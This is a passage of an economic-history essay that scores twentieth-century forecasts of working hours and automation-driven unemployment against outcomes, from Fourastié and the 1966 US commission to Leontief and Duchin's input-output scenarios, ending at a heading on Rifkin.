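In *Les 40 000 heures* (1965), the French economist Jean Fourastié forecast that a man would come to work about 40,000 hours over his whole life. CRÉDOC (1979), a French institute that studies living conditions, quotes the figures behind this forecast as 33 years of work, twelve weeks of leave a year and thirty hours a week, which multiply to 39,600 hours. He put the figures for his own day at 50 years, four weeks and 48 hours.

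The nearest modern equivalent is the working time French law requires for a full pension. The economic research institute OFCE (2025) puts it at 70,800 hours for people born in 1960 and 69,100 for those born from 1979 onwards. The second figure matches 43 years at the legal full-time norm of 1,607 hours a year.

| | Fourastié's present | Fourastié's forecast | French rules, born from 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
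| Years of work | 50 | 33 | 43 |
| Weeks of leave | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Hours a week | 48 | 30 | 35 |
| Hours in a working life | 115,200 | 39,600 | 69,100 |

Fourastié's forecast of lifetime working hours is about 29,000 too low, while a forecast of no change would be about 46,000 too high, so his skill score is about 0.4. He is one of the few forecasters of leisure to do better than "no change". The French have made most of the cut he expected in the working week, less than half of the cut in career length, and hardly any of the increase in holidays. The comparison is rough because it sets actual hours, as Fourastié estimated them, against a legal norm for an unbroken full-time career, and because people born in 1979 are still working under rules that may change.

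He may also simply have been early. French workers worked about 3,000 hours a year in 1880 and about 1,600 around 2000, according to Semaines sociales de France (2024), a Catholic forum on social questions. If hours kept falling at that rate, 0.5% a year, the French would reach his 1,200-hour year in the 2050s.

### What plain extrapolation gave

A forecaster in the mid-1960s could also have extended the American trend without any theory of leisure. The materials are in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, for which Kreps and Spengler had written. It prints annual hours per worker from 1909 to 1964, when the figure was 1,999. The commissioners described the fall as 0.3 to 0.4% a year and expected a "slow and irregular decline" to continue. At the middle of that range, sixty years of decline give

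1,999 × 0.9965^60 ≈ 1,620 hours in 2024

The OECD's figure for 2024 is 1,796.

| Rule applied to the 1964 figure | Hours in 2024 | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,999 | 203 too high |
| Fall of 0.35% a year (the commission's rate) | 1,620 | 176 too low |
| Fall of 0.50% a year (the series from 1947 to 1964) | 1,480 | 316 too low |
| Fall of 0.52% a year (the series from 1909 to 1964) | 1,460 | 336 too low |

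Extrapolating at the commission's rate is slightly more accurate than assuming no change, with a skill of 0.13. Extrapolating the trend directly from the printed series does much worse. The two rates differ largely because people were leaving farms, where hours were longest, a shift that could happen only once. Nonfarm hours fell by about 0.4% a year after 1947.

The starting point and the outcome also come from different series. The commission put the 1950 figure at 2,114 hours, while Whaples cites an estimate of 1,908, which allows for paid holidays and other time off. That gap is larger than the error of the extrapolation, so a series with one definition throughout is a safer test. *Why 3-hour workdays haven't happened yet* (2014) gives 1,909 hours in 1950 and 1,704 in 2011. On those figures, the commission's rate gives an error of about 160 hours and "no change" an error of about 205,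 for a skill of 0.2. Hours fell by 0.19% a year, about half the rate the commission described. A forecaster who expected the old trend to continue was therefore wrong mainly about its pace. Most of the slowdown came later, as *Fortune* notes that annual hours fell twice as fast between 1953 and 1972 as in the next four decades.

### Why Europeans went on cutting hours

Working hours did keep falling in Western Europe. In the estimates Whaples cites, average annual hours across twelve countries fell from 2,170 in 1950 to 1,698 in 1979, twice the percentage fall in the United States. This brought Europeans' hours down to the American level, and Europeans later worked much less than Americans.

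Much of the difference between American and European working time comes from holidays. Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote found in *Work and Leisure in the U.S. and Europe* (2005) that American workers averaged 46.2 weeks of work a year and French workers 40. These figures don't explain why Europeans took the extra free time and Americans didn't.

Edward Prescott argued that higher taxes explain why Europeans work fewer hours than Americans. He put the combined tax on an extra hour's pay at about 40% in the United States and close to 60% in France and Germany by the mid-1990s, and with those rates his model came close to the actual hours in all three countries. Alesina and colleagues object that the result depends on people cutting their hours far more sharply in response to tax than studies of individual workers usually find. With the responses those studies report, tax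 explains only a small part of the gap in hours.

Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote (2005) attribute Europe's shorter working hours to unions and regulation, rather than to taxes as Prescott does. As European industries shrank, unions campaigned to share out the remaining work, and won shorter weeks and longer holidays. These did not seem to raise employment, but they may have spread because time off is worth more when friends and family have it too. Europeans worked longer hours than Americans in the 1950s and 1960s, so this explanation fits the timing better than a lasting European taste for leisure. It is harder to test than Prescott's because countries with strong unions also tend to have high taxes.

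American unions had meanwhile lost interest in a shorter week. *The Great Time Squeeze* (Costello and Brecher, 1990) traces this to the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which required time-and-a-half for hours above the standard week but didn't forbid them. Workers with mortgages came to want the overtime, and employers who paid for health insurance and pensions per worker found it cheaper to lengthen shifts than to hire. By 1963 only 42% of union members favoured a 35-hour week in a Gallup poll. German metalworkers, by contrast, struck for a 37.5-hour week and won it in 1987. Costello and Brecher were campaigning for change and didn't test their explanation statistically, but the law at least supports them. As the sociologist Juliet Schor (2024) told the Senate, the standard American week has not been cut since 1938.

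Women's entry into paid work lowered the average American working week because women worked shorter weeks than men. White women's reported week fell from 41.0 hours in 1950 to 35.5 in 1988, while white men's fell only from 43.4 to 42.4. A good part of the small fall in the average week therefore came from a change in who was working. But women's jobs also added to households' paid hours, which offset much of the fall in men's hours. In time diaries that Whaples reproduces, American men, counting those without jobs, averaged 51.6 hours of paid work a week in 1965 and 44.0 in 1981, while women averaged 18.9 and 23.9. The combined hours of an average man and woman fell only from 70.5 to 67.9. Families may have used a second wage to earn some of the money that forecasters expected them to give up for leisure. Diary comparisons involve a good deal of guesswork, and they cannot show whether women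 took jobs because men's pay had stalled, as Costello and Brecher believe, or because better jobs had opened to them.

### Kahn and Wiener on hours and on machines

*The Year 2000* (1967), by the nuclear strategist turned futurist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener, describes a leisure-oriented society with a working year of about 1,100 hours. People would work four days of seven and a half hours a week for 39 weeks, less ten public holidays. The American figure for 2000 was around 1,800 hours, some 700 more than they described. A forecast of no change would have been about 200 hours too high, which gives Kahn and Wiener a skill of roughly −2.5. They said they were not trying to predict particular aspects of the future, so this is better read as a score for the leisure society they described than for a firm forecast.

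They were much firmer about technology. The book lists one hundred innovations that they called very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people with industrial and academic backgrounds in various sciences judge each one independently. Their scale ran from 1 to 5:

| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bingo | A remarkable prediction that came true |
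| 2 | Okay | A good prediction that came true |
| 3 | Not Yet | Might still happen |
| 4 | Oops | Wrong |
| 5 | What? | Hard to see what the forecasters were thinking |

Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower. About 45 of the hundred forecasts met this standard. The share was about 80% in computers and communication and not much above half in any of the other eight fields. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the general use of computers in business. Human hibernation, for hours or months, and excavation with nuclear explosives were rated near the bottom.

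Luke Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) finds the total hard to interpret because nobody asked other experts in 1967 for their own odds. The judges also disagreed most where the wording was vague. Muehlhauser is more confident that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They endorsed 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list and gave a separate set of "less likely" innovations odds of up to 5 to 1 in favour, or 83%. The main hundred should therefore have been more likely than that, but fewer than half arrived in time.

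Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to trends already visible in 1967. Components were getting steadily better and cheaper, and each fall in cost let more people experiment, which produced further improvement. This feedback is a good reason to trust a trend. A long record is not enough, because working hours had been falling for longer than the cost of computing, and forecasters who relied on that trend were wrong. Each improvement in components funded the next, but nothing comparable shortened the working week. Each cut in hours depended on workers, unions, employers and legislators choosing time over money, and after the war most Americans chose higher pay.

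## The automation alarm and the US commission of 1966

Some Americans feared that the machines expected to bring a four-day week would leave them with no work. They had reason to worry, because unemployment was 2.9% of the labour force in 1953, when the Korean War ended, and settled at a higher level after each recession that followed. From 1955 to 1966 congressmen, journalists, radical intellectuals and a national commission argued over whether automation was to blame.

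### From the hearings of 1955 to the headlines of 1961

Congress first looked into automation while jobs were still plentiful. In 1955 a subcommittee under the Texas congressman Wright Patman heard nine days of evidence from manufacturers, scientists and union leaders. Its findings appeared in the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955). No witness opposed automation. The members expected it to affect only a small share of workers directly. They thought new products would create many jobs in repair and sales, as television had for repairmen in every town. They were most disturbed by a threatened shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled workers.

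They did foresee hardship for middle-aged workers with obsolete skills, and for places like Altoona, Pennsylvania, a railway town that lost work when the railways switched to diesel. But they asked for no broad new economic legislation. The labour force was growing by more than 750,000 people a year, and they said their appraisal "would have to be greatly revised" if automation turned out to be reducing these newcomers' chances of a job.

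By 1961 many people thought this had happened. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, with a ten-month recession in between. Time's *The Automation Jobless*, published in February 1961, reported 5.4 million people out of work and quoted the labour director of Illinois, who believed that most of his state's 315,000 unemployed were victims of automation. The article conceded that nobody had yet separated the jobs lost to machines from those lost to the recession. In May President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for retraining several hundred thousand workers whose skills automation and industrial change had made obsolete.

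Others went further. *Cybernation*, an article in the left-wing magazine Dissent, predicted that the question would very soon be whether industrial workers had any working hours at all, or at least how many millions of them would be jobless. The economist Robert Heilbroner warned that machines would gradually make human labour redundant. He thought office workers who sorted, filed and checked were now under threat too, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013).

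### The Triple Revolution

The fullest statement of the alarm is a memorandum to President Johnson from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964). The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of the computer with the self-regulating machine. The memorandum's signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and Michael Harrington, who wrote about American poverty. According to Modern Age, a conservative journal, more than five hundred newspapers and magazines discussed it within a year.

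The signers wrote mostly about cybernation. They argued that most people in an industrial economy get the right to consume by holding a job, so workers displaced by machines lose their wages and can no longer buy what the machines make. Factories then run below capacity, and other workers lose their jobs too. The signers concluded that the government should guarantee every family an adequate income as a right, whether or not anyone in it worked. They also wanted more teachers, public works and cheap housing, but thought it would be deceptive to present such programmes as likely to produce full employment.

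They declined to say how fast any of this would happen, writing that "no responsible observer" would attempt to describe the exact pace. The predictions are still definite enough to check:

- Productivity, meaning output per hour worked, had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963 and would speed up.
- Raising demand enough to employ everyone would become harder every year.
- Private employers would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years.
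- Black unemployment would not drop substantially.
- A permanent jobless class was forming.

In its covering letter, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution said radical measures would be needed "in the very near future" and predicted unprecedented disorder if the government did not adopt policies like the committee's.

Their most striking evidence was that, of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had provided only about 200,000 "through its own efforts". Commentary's *Automation and the State* breaks down the same number of jobs for 1957 to 1963. Government hired 46% of the new workers, government purchases accounted for 19%, nonprofit institutions for 16%, and part-time jobs that arose from private demand for 14%. That leaves 5%, or about 215,000 jobs, which is probably where the memorandum's figure comes from. If so, the figure leaves out everyone private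 firms hired part-time or to fill government orders. The count also starts at the peak of a business cycle and runs through two recessions. Private hiring was weak in those years, but the figure is a poor guide to what it would be in a boom.

### The commission's mandate and members

Johnson's staff replied politely and mentioned that he had asked Congress for a commission on the subject. Senators had been proposing one since July 1963. Their bills appear in the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964). One bill would have told the commission to study how general unemployment was related to the effects of particular technologies. Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress in August 1964. It had a year to assess the pace of technological change, identify the workers, industries and places that would lose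 jobs in the next ten years, and recommend what government, employers and unions should do.

The fourteen members included two economists: Howard Bowen, the chairman, and Robert Solow of MIT, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on economic growth. Daniel Bell was a sociologist. Walter Reuther of the United Auto Workers was one of three union presidents. The businessmen included Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, and Thomas Watson of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. Whitney Young led the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation. The members met for two days a month, heard many witnesses and commissioned studies that fill 1,787 pages of appendices.

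In its report of February 1966, the commission rejected both the belief that machines were about to make paid work obsolete and the complacent view that technology caused no serious problems. It wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It held that technology largely determined which workers lost their jobs, while total demand for goods and services determined how many were out of work and for how long.

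The commission's members disagreed more about tone and remedies than about this diagnosis. The three union presidents, joined by Young and the public member Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, regretted that the report lacked urgency, but agreed that the problems of the next decade were not economically unsolvable. The power company executive Philip Sporn, joined by Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, thought the report gave technology too little credit. Sporn also objected to the plan to make the regional Federal Reserve banks responsible for reviving depressed areas. He attributed the troubles of Appalachian coal mining largely to customers switching to more convenient fuels. The union presidents wanted national economic planning, while Sporn rejected even a permanent citizens' panel on national goals.

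Johnson had specially asked the members how long the working day, week, year and lifetime should be. After many hours of debate, they reported only that they had failed to agree and that there was no point in documenting their differences.

### The arithmetic of unemployment

The commissioners' analysis rests on a relation that is true by definition. Output is the number of people at work, times the hours each of them works, times output per hour. For small yearly changes the growth rates add up, so

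growth in jobs = output growth − productivity growth + yearly fall in hours

Unemployment falls when jobs grow faster than the labour force, which means when

output growth > productivity growth + labour force growth − yearly fall in hours

Productivity had grown by 2.8% a year since 1947 if government workers are included. The labour force grew by 1.5% a year from 1953 to 1960, and the commissioners expected 1.9% for the next five years. Hours per worker were falling by 0.3% to 0.4% a year, and the table uses the midpoint.

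| Period | Productivity | Labour force | Fall in hours | Output growth needed | Actual output growth | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–60 | 2.8% | 1.5% | 0.35% | 3.95% | 2.4% | 2.9% to 5.6% |
| 1960–65 | 2.8% | 1.5–1.9% | 0.35% | 3.95–4.35% | just over 4.5% | 5.6% to 4.1% |
| The next decade | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.35% | 4.35% | | |

The relation correctly predicts the direction of the change in unemployment in both periods, and roughly its size in 1960–65. In those years output grew 0.2 to 0.6 points a year faster than was needed to keep unemployment steady. Over five years that should have cut unemployment by one to three points, and it fell by one and a half.

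For 1953–60 the size is badly off. A yearly shortfall of 1.55 points over seven years should have raised unemployment by more than ten points, and it rose by less than three. The explanation is that productivity did not grow by 2.8% in those years. The commissioners calculated that only 0.4 points more growth would have kept unemployment steady, given the productivity actually recorded. That puts the growth needed at 2.8%, and so productivity growth at

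2.8 − 1.5 + 0.35 = 1.65%

This fits poorly with their remark that productivity rose faster than usual in the late 1950s, but it strengthens their case. If automation had been destroying jobs at an unusual rate, output per hour should have risen unusually fast over the whole period. Instead, it seems to have risen slowly.

An identity can't show what causes what, and The Triple Revolution made much the same calculation as the commission. It estimated that output had to grow by $30 billion a year to stop unemployment from rising. That is 4.4% of 1965 output of $676 billion, close to the commission's rate. The two disagreed about whether the government could get demand to grow that fast. The Triple Revolution argued that recent experience had shown this to be impossible.

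The best test was the tax cut that Congress passed in early 1964, weeks before the memorandum. Unemployment fell from 5.0% in August 1964 to 3.8% in February 1966, while productivity kept rising. Military spending on Vietnam contributed to the later part of the fall, but, like the tax cut, it worked by raising demand.

The commissioners also checked who was getting the new jobs. If machines now required skills that the unemployed lacked, extra demand should have produced a shortage of educated workers and done little for the rest. In 1965 the unemployment rate fell from 7.6% to 5.9% for people with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8% to 4.1% for high school graduates, and only from 1.5% to 1.4% for college graduates. The commissioners compared the labour market to a queue from which employers hire the most attractive applicants first. Education moves a person up the queue, but demand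 determines how far down it employers hire.

This made their reassurance conditional. American output had seldom, if ever, grown faster than 3.5% a year for long, and they were asking for more than 4% a year for a decade. If unemployment crept up again, they wrote, public policy would be at fault, not technological change. Such a forecast is hard to refute, because forecasters can blame any later rise in unemployment on the government. The prediction about productivity is easier to check, since technology could not be causing mass unemployment unless output per hour was growing much faster.

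### How long an invention takes to matter

The commissioners could rule out a sudden wave of job losses only if new technology spread slowly enough for people to anticipate it. Frank Lynn studied twenty major innovations for them that had entered commercial development between 1885 and 1950. He measured the average time from a basic discovery to the recognition that it could be sold, and from there to the first commercial product.

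| Period | Discovery to recognised commercial potential | Commercial development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 years | 7 years | 37 years |
| 1920–44 | 16 years | 8 years | 24 years |
| 1945–64 | 9 years | 5 years | 14 years |

Consumer products took an average of 20 years and industrial products 34. The economist Edwin Mansfield followed twelve innovations in four industries, among them the diesel locomotive, the continuous mining machine and the high-speed bottle filler. On average, about 14 years passed between invention and first use. It then took one to fifteen more years for half the firms in an industry to adopt the innovation. Unlike Lynn, he found only a slight and unclear tendency for innovations to spread faster than before.

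The commissioners concluded from these two studies that a major discovery may wait 14 years for its first commercial use and perhaps another five before it affects the economy much. They inferred that most of the technologies that would matter economically within ten years were already in a "readily identifiable stage of commercial development". An innovation that was to have a large effect by 1976 had to be on sale by about 1971, and given Lynn's five years of development, firms had to be working on it already in 1966.

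This leaves no margin for an innovation that moves faster than average. Lynn's latest group can contain only a few cases, and both men studied successes, which are easier to identify afterwards than in advance. Still, the rule held for its decade. Computers, numerically controlled machine tools and container ships were all in commercial use by 1966, and the microprocessor, first sold in 1971, had little effect on most workplaces until the 1980s. But the rule is no use to a forecaster looking twenty or thirty years ahead. Congress had asked the commissioners about ten years, and they did not try to look further.

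### How the forecasts turned out

Official annual averages show what happened to unemployment after the debate.

| Year | 1964 | 1966 | 1969 | 1971 | 1973 | 1975 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.2% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 5.8% |

For the first five years the alarmists were wrong on nearly every point. Demand rose enough to bring unemployment down to 3.5% in 1969. A forecast of no change from 1964 would have been 1.7 points too high, and a forecast of rising unemployment would have been further off. Private employers outside farming added about nine million workers between 1964 and 1969, when the memorandum had predicted no significant number. The unemployment rate for Black and other non-white workers fell from 9.8% to 6.4%. The share of adults working or looking for work rose from 58.7% in 1964 to 60.1% in 1969 and 63.7% in 1979, mostly because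 more women took jobs. The signers had expected people to keep giving up the search for work.

The commissioners were largely right about the same years. They had urged the government to cut unemployment to 3.5% or lower by the start of 1967, and the annual average reached that level in 1969.

The commission's assumptions failed in the 1970s. At its request, BLS projected occupations for 1975, assuming 3% unemployment in that year. The commissioners stressed that they did not endorse that rate as a goal, but they did assume that neither the public nor officials would let demand grow slowly again. The actual rate was 8.5%, 5.5 points higher. A forecast that unemployment would stay at the 4.0% of early 1966 would have been off by 4.5 points, so the assumption had a skill of about −0.2 relative to that no-change forecast.

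The Triple Revolution warned of high unemployment, and the rate reached 8.5% in 1975, but not for the reason it gave. Its explanation required productivity growth to speed up, but it slowed sharply, from nearly 3% a year in the postwar decades to a little over 1% between 1973 and 1979. Employment grew by about 20 million during the 1970s, but the labour force grew faster, by around 2.7% a year after 1973, as women and the large postwar generation came looking for work. The worst of the unemployment followed the 1973–74 rise in oil prices and a deep recession.

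Almost everyone in the debate had expected productivity to grow at least as fast as before. Bell argued against the alarmists in *The Bogey of Automation*, a 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books, and Leon Keyserling, formerly President Truman's chief economic adviser, wrote to the magazine to agree. His one reservation was that Bell relied too much on long-run averages, because the faster growth of the latest years was likely to persist or accelerate. Another letter to the magazine quoted the economist Solomon Fabricant, who had warned that measures of technological change differed widely. Those differences are a fair reason to distrust small movements in productivity, but the slowdown after 1973 more than halved the growth rate.

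The commissioners were also too confident that governments could manage demand. Wassily Leontief, an economist at Harvard, reviewed their report for The New York Review of Books in December 1966 and complained that they had not even asked what would stop higher wages and prices from cancelling out the effect of a budget deficit. This was slightly unfair, since they acknowledged the danger of inflation and called for "effective means" of fighting its causes. But they named hardly any apart from training more skilled workers. Leontief's concern proved justified in the 1970s, when inflation made governments reluctant to spend their way back to full employment.

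### What the alarmists got right

The signers were describing real people, and much of the evidence comes from the commissioners. The number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, as output per hour on farms rose by 5.7% a year and farm output by only 1.4%. Many of those who left had little schooling and, as the commissioners put it, "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". Black workers moved from farms to cities just as the cities were losing less skilled factory jobs. Coal mining lost 46% of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, often in valleys with no other employer. National averages hide such losses, because the unemployment rate falls as much when a teacher in California finds a job as when a miner in West Virginia does.

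The commissioners also warned that if non-white workers kept the same share of each occupation as in 1964, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate. If they kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, it would be about two and a half times the national rate. The actual rate was 13.8%, or 1.6 times the national rate. The gap was smaller than in either calculation partly because the recession also hit white workers hard. But non-white unemployment was still higher than in 1964, and the alarmists' fear that it would stay high was much closer to the truth over ten years than over five.

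The signers had pointed out that military and space spending took up 10% of national output and kept unemployment from being several times higher. Unemployment reached its lowest point of the decade while the United States was fighting in Vietnam. The armed forces had grown by nearly 800,000 people since 1964, about 1% of the labour force. If all of them had been looking for civilian work instead, the 1969 rate might have been about 4.5%, still lower than in 1964. But war production also created civilian jobs, so the late 1960s do not clearly show what peacetime policy could achieve. By 1973, with American troops out of Vietnam, the rate was 4.9%.

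Leontief made the hardest argument to answer. He asked readers to imagine a 1907 commission on technology reporting on the prospects of horses. Their numbers had been rising since counting began, the supply of oats per horse was growing, and their working year was getting shorter. The commission would have extended these trends and recommended raising demand. The number of American horses peaked at about 20 million around 1910, and then cars, trucks and tractors replaced them. Farm output per horse would have risen sharply as the horses disappeared, and no amount of government spending could have kept them in work.

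The commission's arithmetic doesn't rule out this outcome. It shows how fast output must grow to keep people employed at a given rate of productivity growth, and if machines could do nearly everything, productivity would rise too quickly for any government to raise demand to match. The computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon expected machines to match human abilities soon, yet he mocked the "criers of alarm" in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*. The productivity figures for the 1960s support him, because output per hour was rising at about 3% a year, a rate that demand could easily match.

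Leontief did not predict that machines would replace people by 1976 as they had replaced horses. He thought people would use their votes to prevent it, and that the real issue was how national income would be divided between workers and the owners of machines. The commissioners came close to this issue when they asked Congress to study a guaranteed minimum income, which "The Triple Revolution" had demanded. They justified it as help for people who could not earn enough and insisted that it had nothing to do with fear of technological change.

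## Forecasts of job loss from computers, 1978 to 1995

Fear of automation returned in the late 1970s with the microprocessor, a computer on a single chip. Unemployment was higher than in the 1960s, and this time office workers felt threatened too. According to Hunt and Hunt's *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (1986), clerical workers rose from just under one in ten American employees in 1940 to one in five in 1980.

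### Warnings from France and Britain

In 1978 two senior French civil servants, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, reported to President Giscard d'Estaing on the computerisation of society. They estimated that new systems could let banks and insurers do without up to 30% of their staff within ten years. This was a possible saving, which firms could make by hiring fewer people. Neither industry shrank in that decade. French banks had about as many staff in the late 1980s as in 1978, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly exact, and they cut staff only slowly afterwards.

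American life insurers' sales rose by more than 49% between 1970 and 1980 while their workforce grew by only 9.8%, according to *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Computers saved a great deal of labour, but insurers still needed more workers to handle the extra business.

Clive Jenkins and Barrie Sherman, two officials of a British white-collar union, went further in *The Collapse of Work* (1979). They expected Britain to lose about five million jobs in roughly 25 years, leaving about a fifth of the workforce unemployed. Unemployment reached 11.9% in 1984, which seemed to support their forecast, but by 2003 it was 5%, and the number of people in work had risen from about 25 million to 28 million. Their forecast of some 20 million people in work was about 29% too low, while a forecast of no change would have been 11%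 too low, so its skill was about −1.6.

### Leontief's horses

In 1966 Wassily Leontief used horses to mock the national commission's optimism, and by the late 1970s he thought the danger to jobs was close. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) described a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and needed fewer than fifty men a shift. Leontief argued that Americans had adapted to earlier labour-saving machines by working less, but that the working week had hardly changed since the mid-1940s. Without shorter hours, he expected a slow, steady rise in involuntary unemployment. He repeated his point that people, unlike horses, can vote, and wanted government to shorten the week and support family incomes.

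Leontief (1983) put the comparison more starkly in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, writing that people's role as the most important factor in production would decrease just as that of farm horses had, until tractors replaced them all. He gave no date, so the comparison can't be scored, but his expectation of steadily rising unemployment can be checked against later figures. The American unemployment rate was above 10% when he was writing, but Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) counts several later periods at 5.5% or lower. Employment rose from about 101 million in 1983 to 137 million in 2000.

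### How an input-output model counts jobs

Leontief had won the Nobel prize in 1973 for a method that could quantify such worries. It uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The early tables had large gaps. *Leontief–BLS Partnership* (2001) reports that in the 1929 table, the car industry made $5,454 million worth of cars, but Leontief could trace only $4,903 million worth to buyers.

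Dividing each purchase by the buying industry's output gives a matrix A of input requirements per unit of output. If x is the list of industry outputs and y is final demand (what households, governments, investors and foreigners buy), then output must cover both the industries' own needs and final demand:

x = Ax + y, so x = (I − A)⁻¹ y

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Multiplying each industry's output by its labour per unit of output gives the number of jobs.

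Take an imaginary economy with two industries. Each $1 of goods requires 30 cents of goods and 10 cents of services, and each $1 of services requires 20 cents of goods and 40 cents of services. Final demand is $100 million of goods and $200 million of services. The formula gives

goods output = 1.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = $250 million

services output = 0.25 × 100 + 1.75 × 200 = $375 million

Suppose each $1 million of goods takes two clerks and six other workers, and each $1 million of services takes eight clerks and eight others. Suppose also that computers halve the number of clerks needed, and that firms buy an extra $20 million of goods a year in the form of those computers.

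| | Goods output | Services output | Clerks | Other workers | All workers | Clerks' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old technology | $250m | $375m | 3,500 | 4,500 | 8,000 | 44% |
| Half the clerks per unit of output | $250m | $375m | 1,750 | 4,500 | 6,250 | 28% |
| The same, plus the new computers | $280m | $380m | 1,800 | 4,720 | 6,520 | 28% |

Making the computers creates 270 jobs, some of them in services, which a study of offices alone would miss. The total number of jobs still falls by 18.5%, because final demand apart from the computers is held fixed. That demand would have to grow by about 23% to employ everyone again, and the calculation does not determine whether it will.

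### The scenarios for 1990 and 2000

Leontief and his colleague Faye Duchin built a much larger version that covered the whole American economy and 53 occupations, with investment in each industry depending on how fast that industry grew. They first issued the results in 1984 and then published them as a book, *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (Leontief and Duchin, 1986).

They ran four scenarios. In the first, technology stayed as it was in 1980. The second added computers, robots and electronic office equipment slowly, and the third added them quickly. With rapid adoption, the economy of 2000 would need 11.4% fewer workers than with no further automation, and 45% fewer clerical workers. Even so, there would be 76% more jobs than in 1978, compared with 98% more without further automation. In 1990, there would be 49% more jobs than in 1978 with rapid adoption, compared with 53%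 more without further automation.

These totals exceeded any plausible labour force, so in the fourth scenario they kept the rapid adoption and cut final demand, by 4.4% for 1990 and 17.8% for 2000, until there were just enough workers. Because this scenario assumes full employment, it can show how much people could consume in that case, but not whether everyone would have a job.

The official household survey allows a rough check on the rapid-adoption scenario. The survey moved cashiers from clerical to sales work in 1983, so the figures below include them in clerical work throughout. Other category changes could shift the shares by about a percentage point.

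| | 1978 | Forecast for 2000 | Actual in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in jobs since 1978 | | 76% | 43% |
| Professional and technical share | 15.6% | 19.8% | about 19% |
| Managers' share | 9.5% | 7.2% | about 14.5% |
| Clerical share | 17.8% | 11.4% | about 16% |

The forecast of total employment was about 23% too high. The forecast of professionals' share of jobs was very accurate. The clerical share fell by less than a third as much as forecast, so assuming it would stay at its 1978 level would have been closer. The managers' share moved in the opposite direction from the forecast. Across the three groups, the errors in forecast shares add up to about 13 percentage points, compared with 10 for assuming no change. This gives the forecast a skill score of about −0.3, where 0 would mean it did as well as assuming no change.

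### Separating the total from the mix

The numbers of jobs for 1995, which Hunt and Hunt obtained from Duchin, make it possible to separate the two kinds of error. The forecast was for 17.8 million clerical jobs out of 143.8 million, a share of 12.4%. The survey counted about 21.1 million out of 124.9 million, or 16.9%, again with cashiers included. The clerical forecast was therefore 3.3 million too low, and the error splits into two parts:

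error from the total = (143.8 − 124.9) × 16.9% = +3.2 million

error from the mix = 143.8 × (12.4% − 16.9%) = −6.5 million

The economy had far fewer jobs than forecast, and clerks held a much larger share of them than forecast. The overestimate of total jobs offset half the error from underestimating clerks' share.

The total was wrong because the forecast included too little productivity growth, a surprising flaw in one remembered for taking automation seriously. Final demand grew roughly as assumed. American output doubled between 1978 and 2000, which is about what the no-automation scenario implies, since it needed 98% more workers with unchanged technology. But output per worker rose by about 40%, while the computers in the rapid-adoption scenario raised it by only about 12%, and Leontief and Duchin allowed no other source of productivity growth. Hunt and Hunt point to the oddest result,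 a projected 46% rise in the number of farmers and farm workers between 1982 and 1995, which follows from feeding a growing population with no improvement in farming except computers.

The error in the occupational mix came mainly from the office assumptions. The two economists assumed that word processors would save 80% of typing time, a fivefold gain in output per hour, and that 70% of typists would use them by 1990. The 80% figure came from a short, unsigned article in a trade magazine, while other studies they cited found labour savings of 20% to 50%. They also assumed that the machines would create no lasting extra work, such as additional drafts. Hunt and Hunt thought this was wrong because offices buy word processors partly to produce more and better documents.

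The model took final demand as given from the BLS moderate-growth projection. Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori (1987), in *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment*, object that cheaper production therefore could not lower prices and raise sales in the model. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that the model ignored imports, so in its results every extra machine that firms bought created American jobs.

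Leontief and Duchin stated their assumptions openly, so critics could challenge each one. They concluded that it was "not yet possible to pass a final verdict" on technological unemployment by 2000, and that they would first have to include other kinds of technical change, which would alter what people bought. In the book they expected no dramatic unemployment if the economy moved smoothly to the new technologies. But they warned that 744,000 managers and more than five million clerical workers might be unemployed in 1990, while other jobs stood empty, if schools and training went on preparing people for the jobs of 1978. The United States had about seven million unemployed people across all occupations in 1990, so clerical unemployment was nowhere near that scale.

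Critics of these forecasts also overestimated clerical growth. BLS projected that clerical jobs would grow by 26.5% from 1982 to 1995, and Hunt and Hunt expected them to grow at or slightly below the average rate for all occupations. Clerical jobs, including cashiers, grew by about 15%, while total employment grew by 25%. Clerical growth was roughly halfway between the BLS projection and the 1.4% fall projected with the Leontief–Duchin model.

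### Rifkin's end of work

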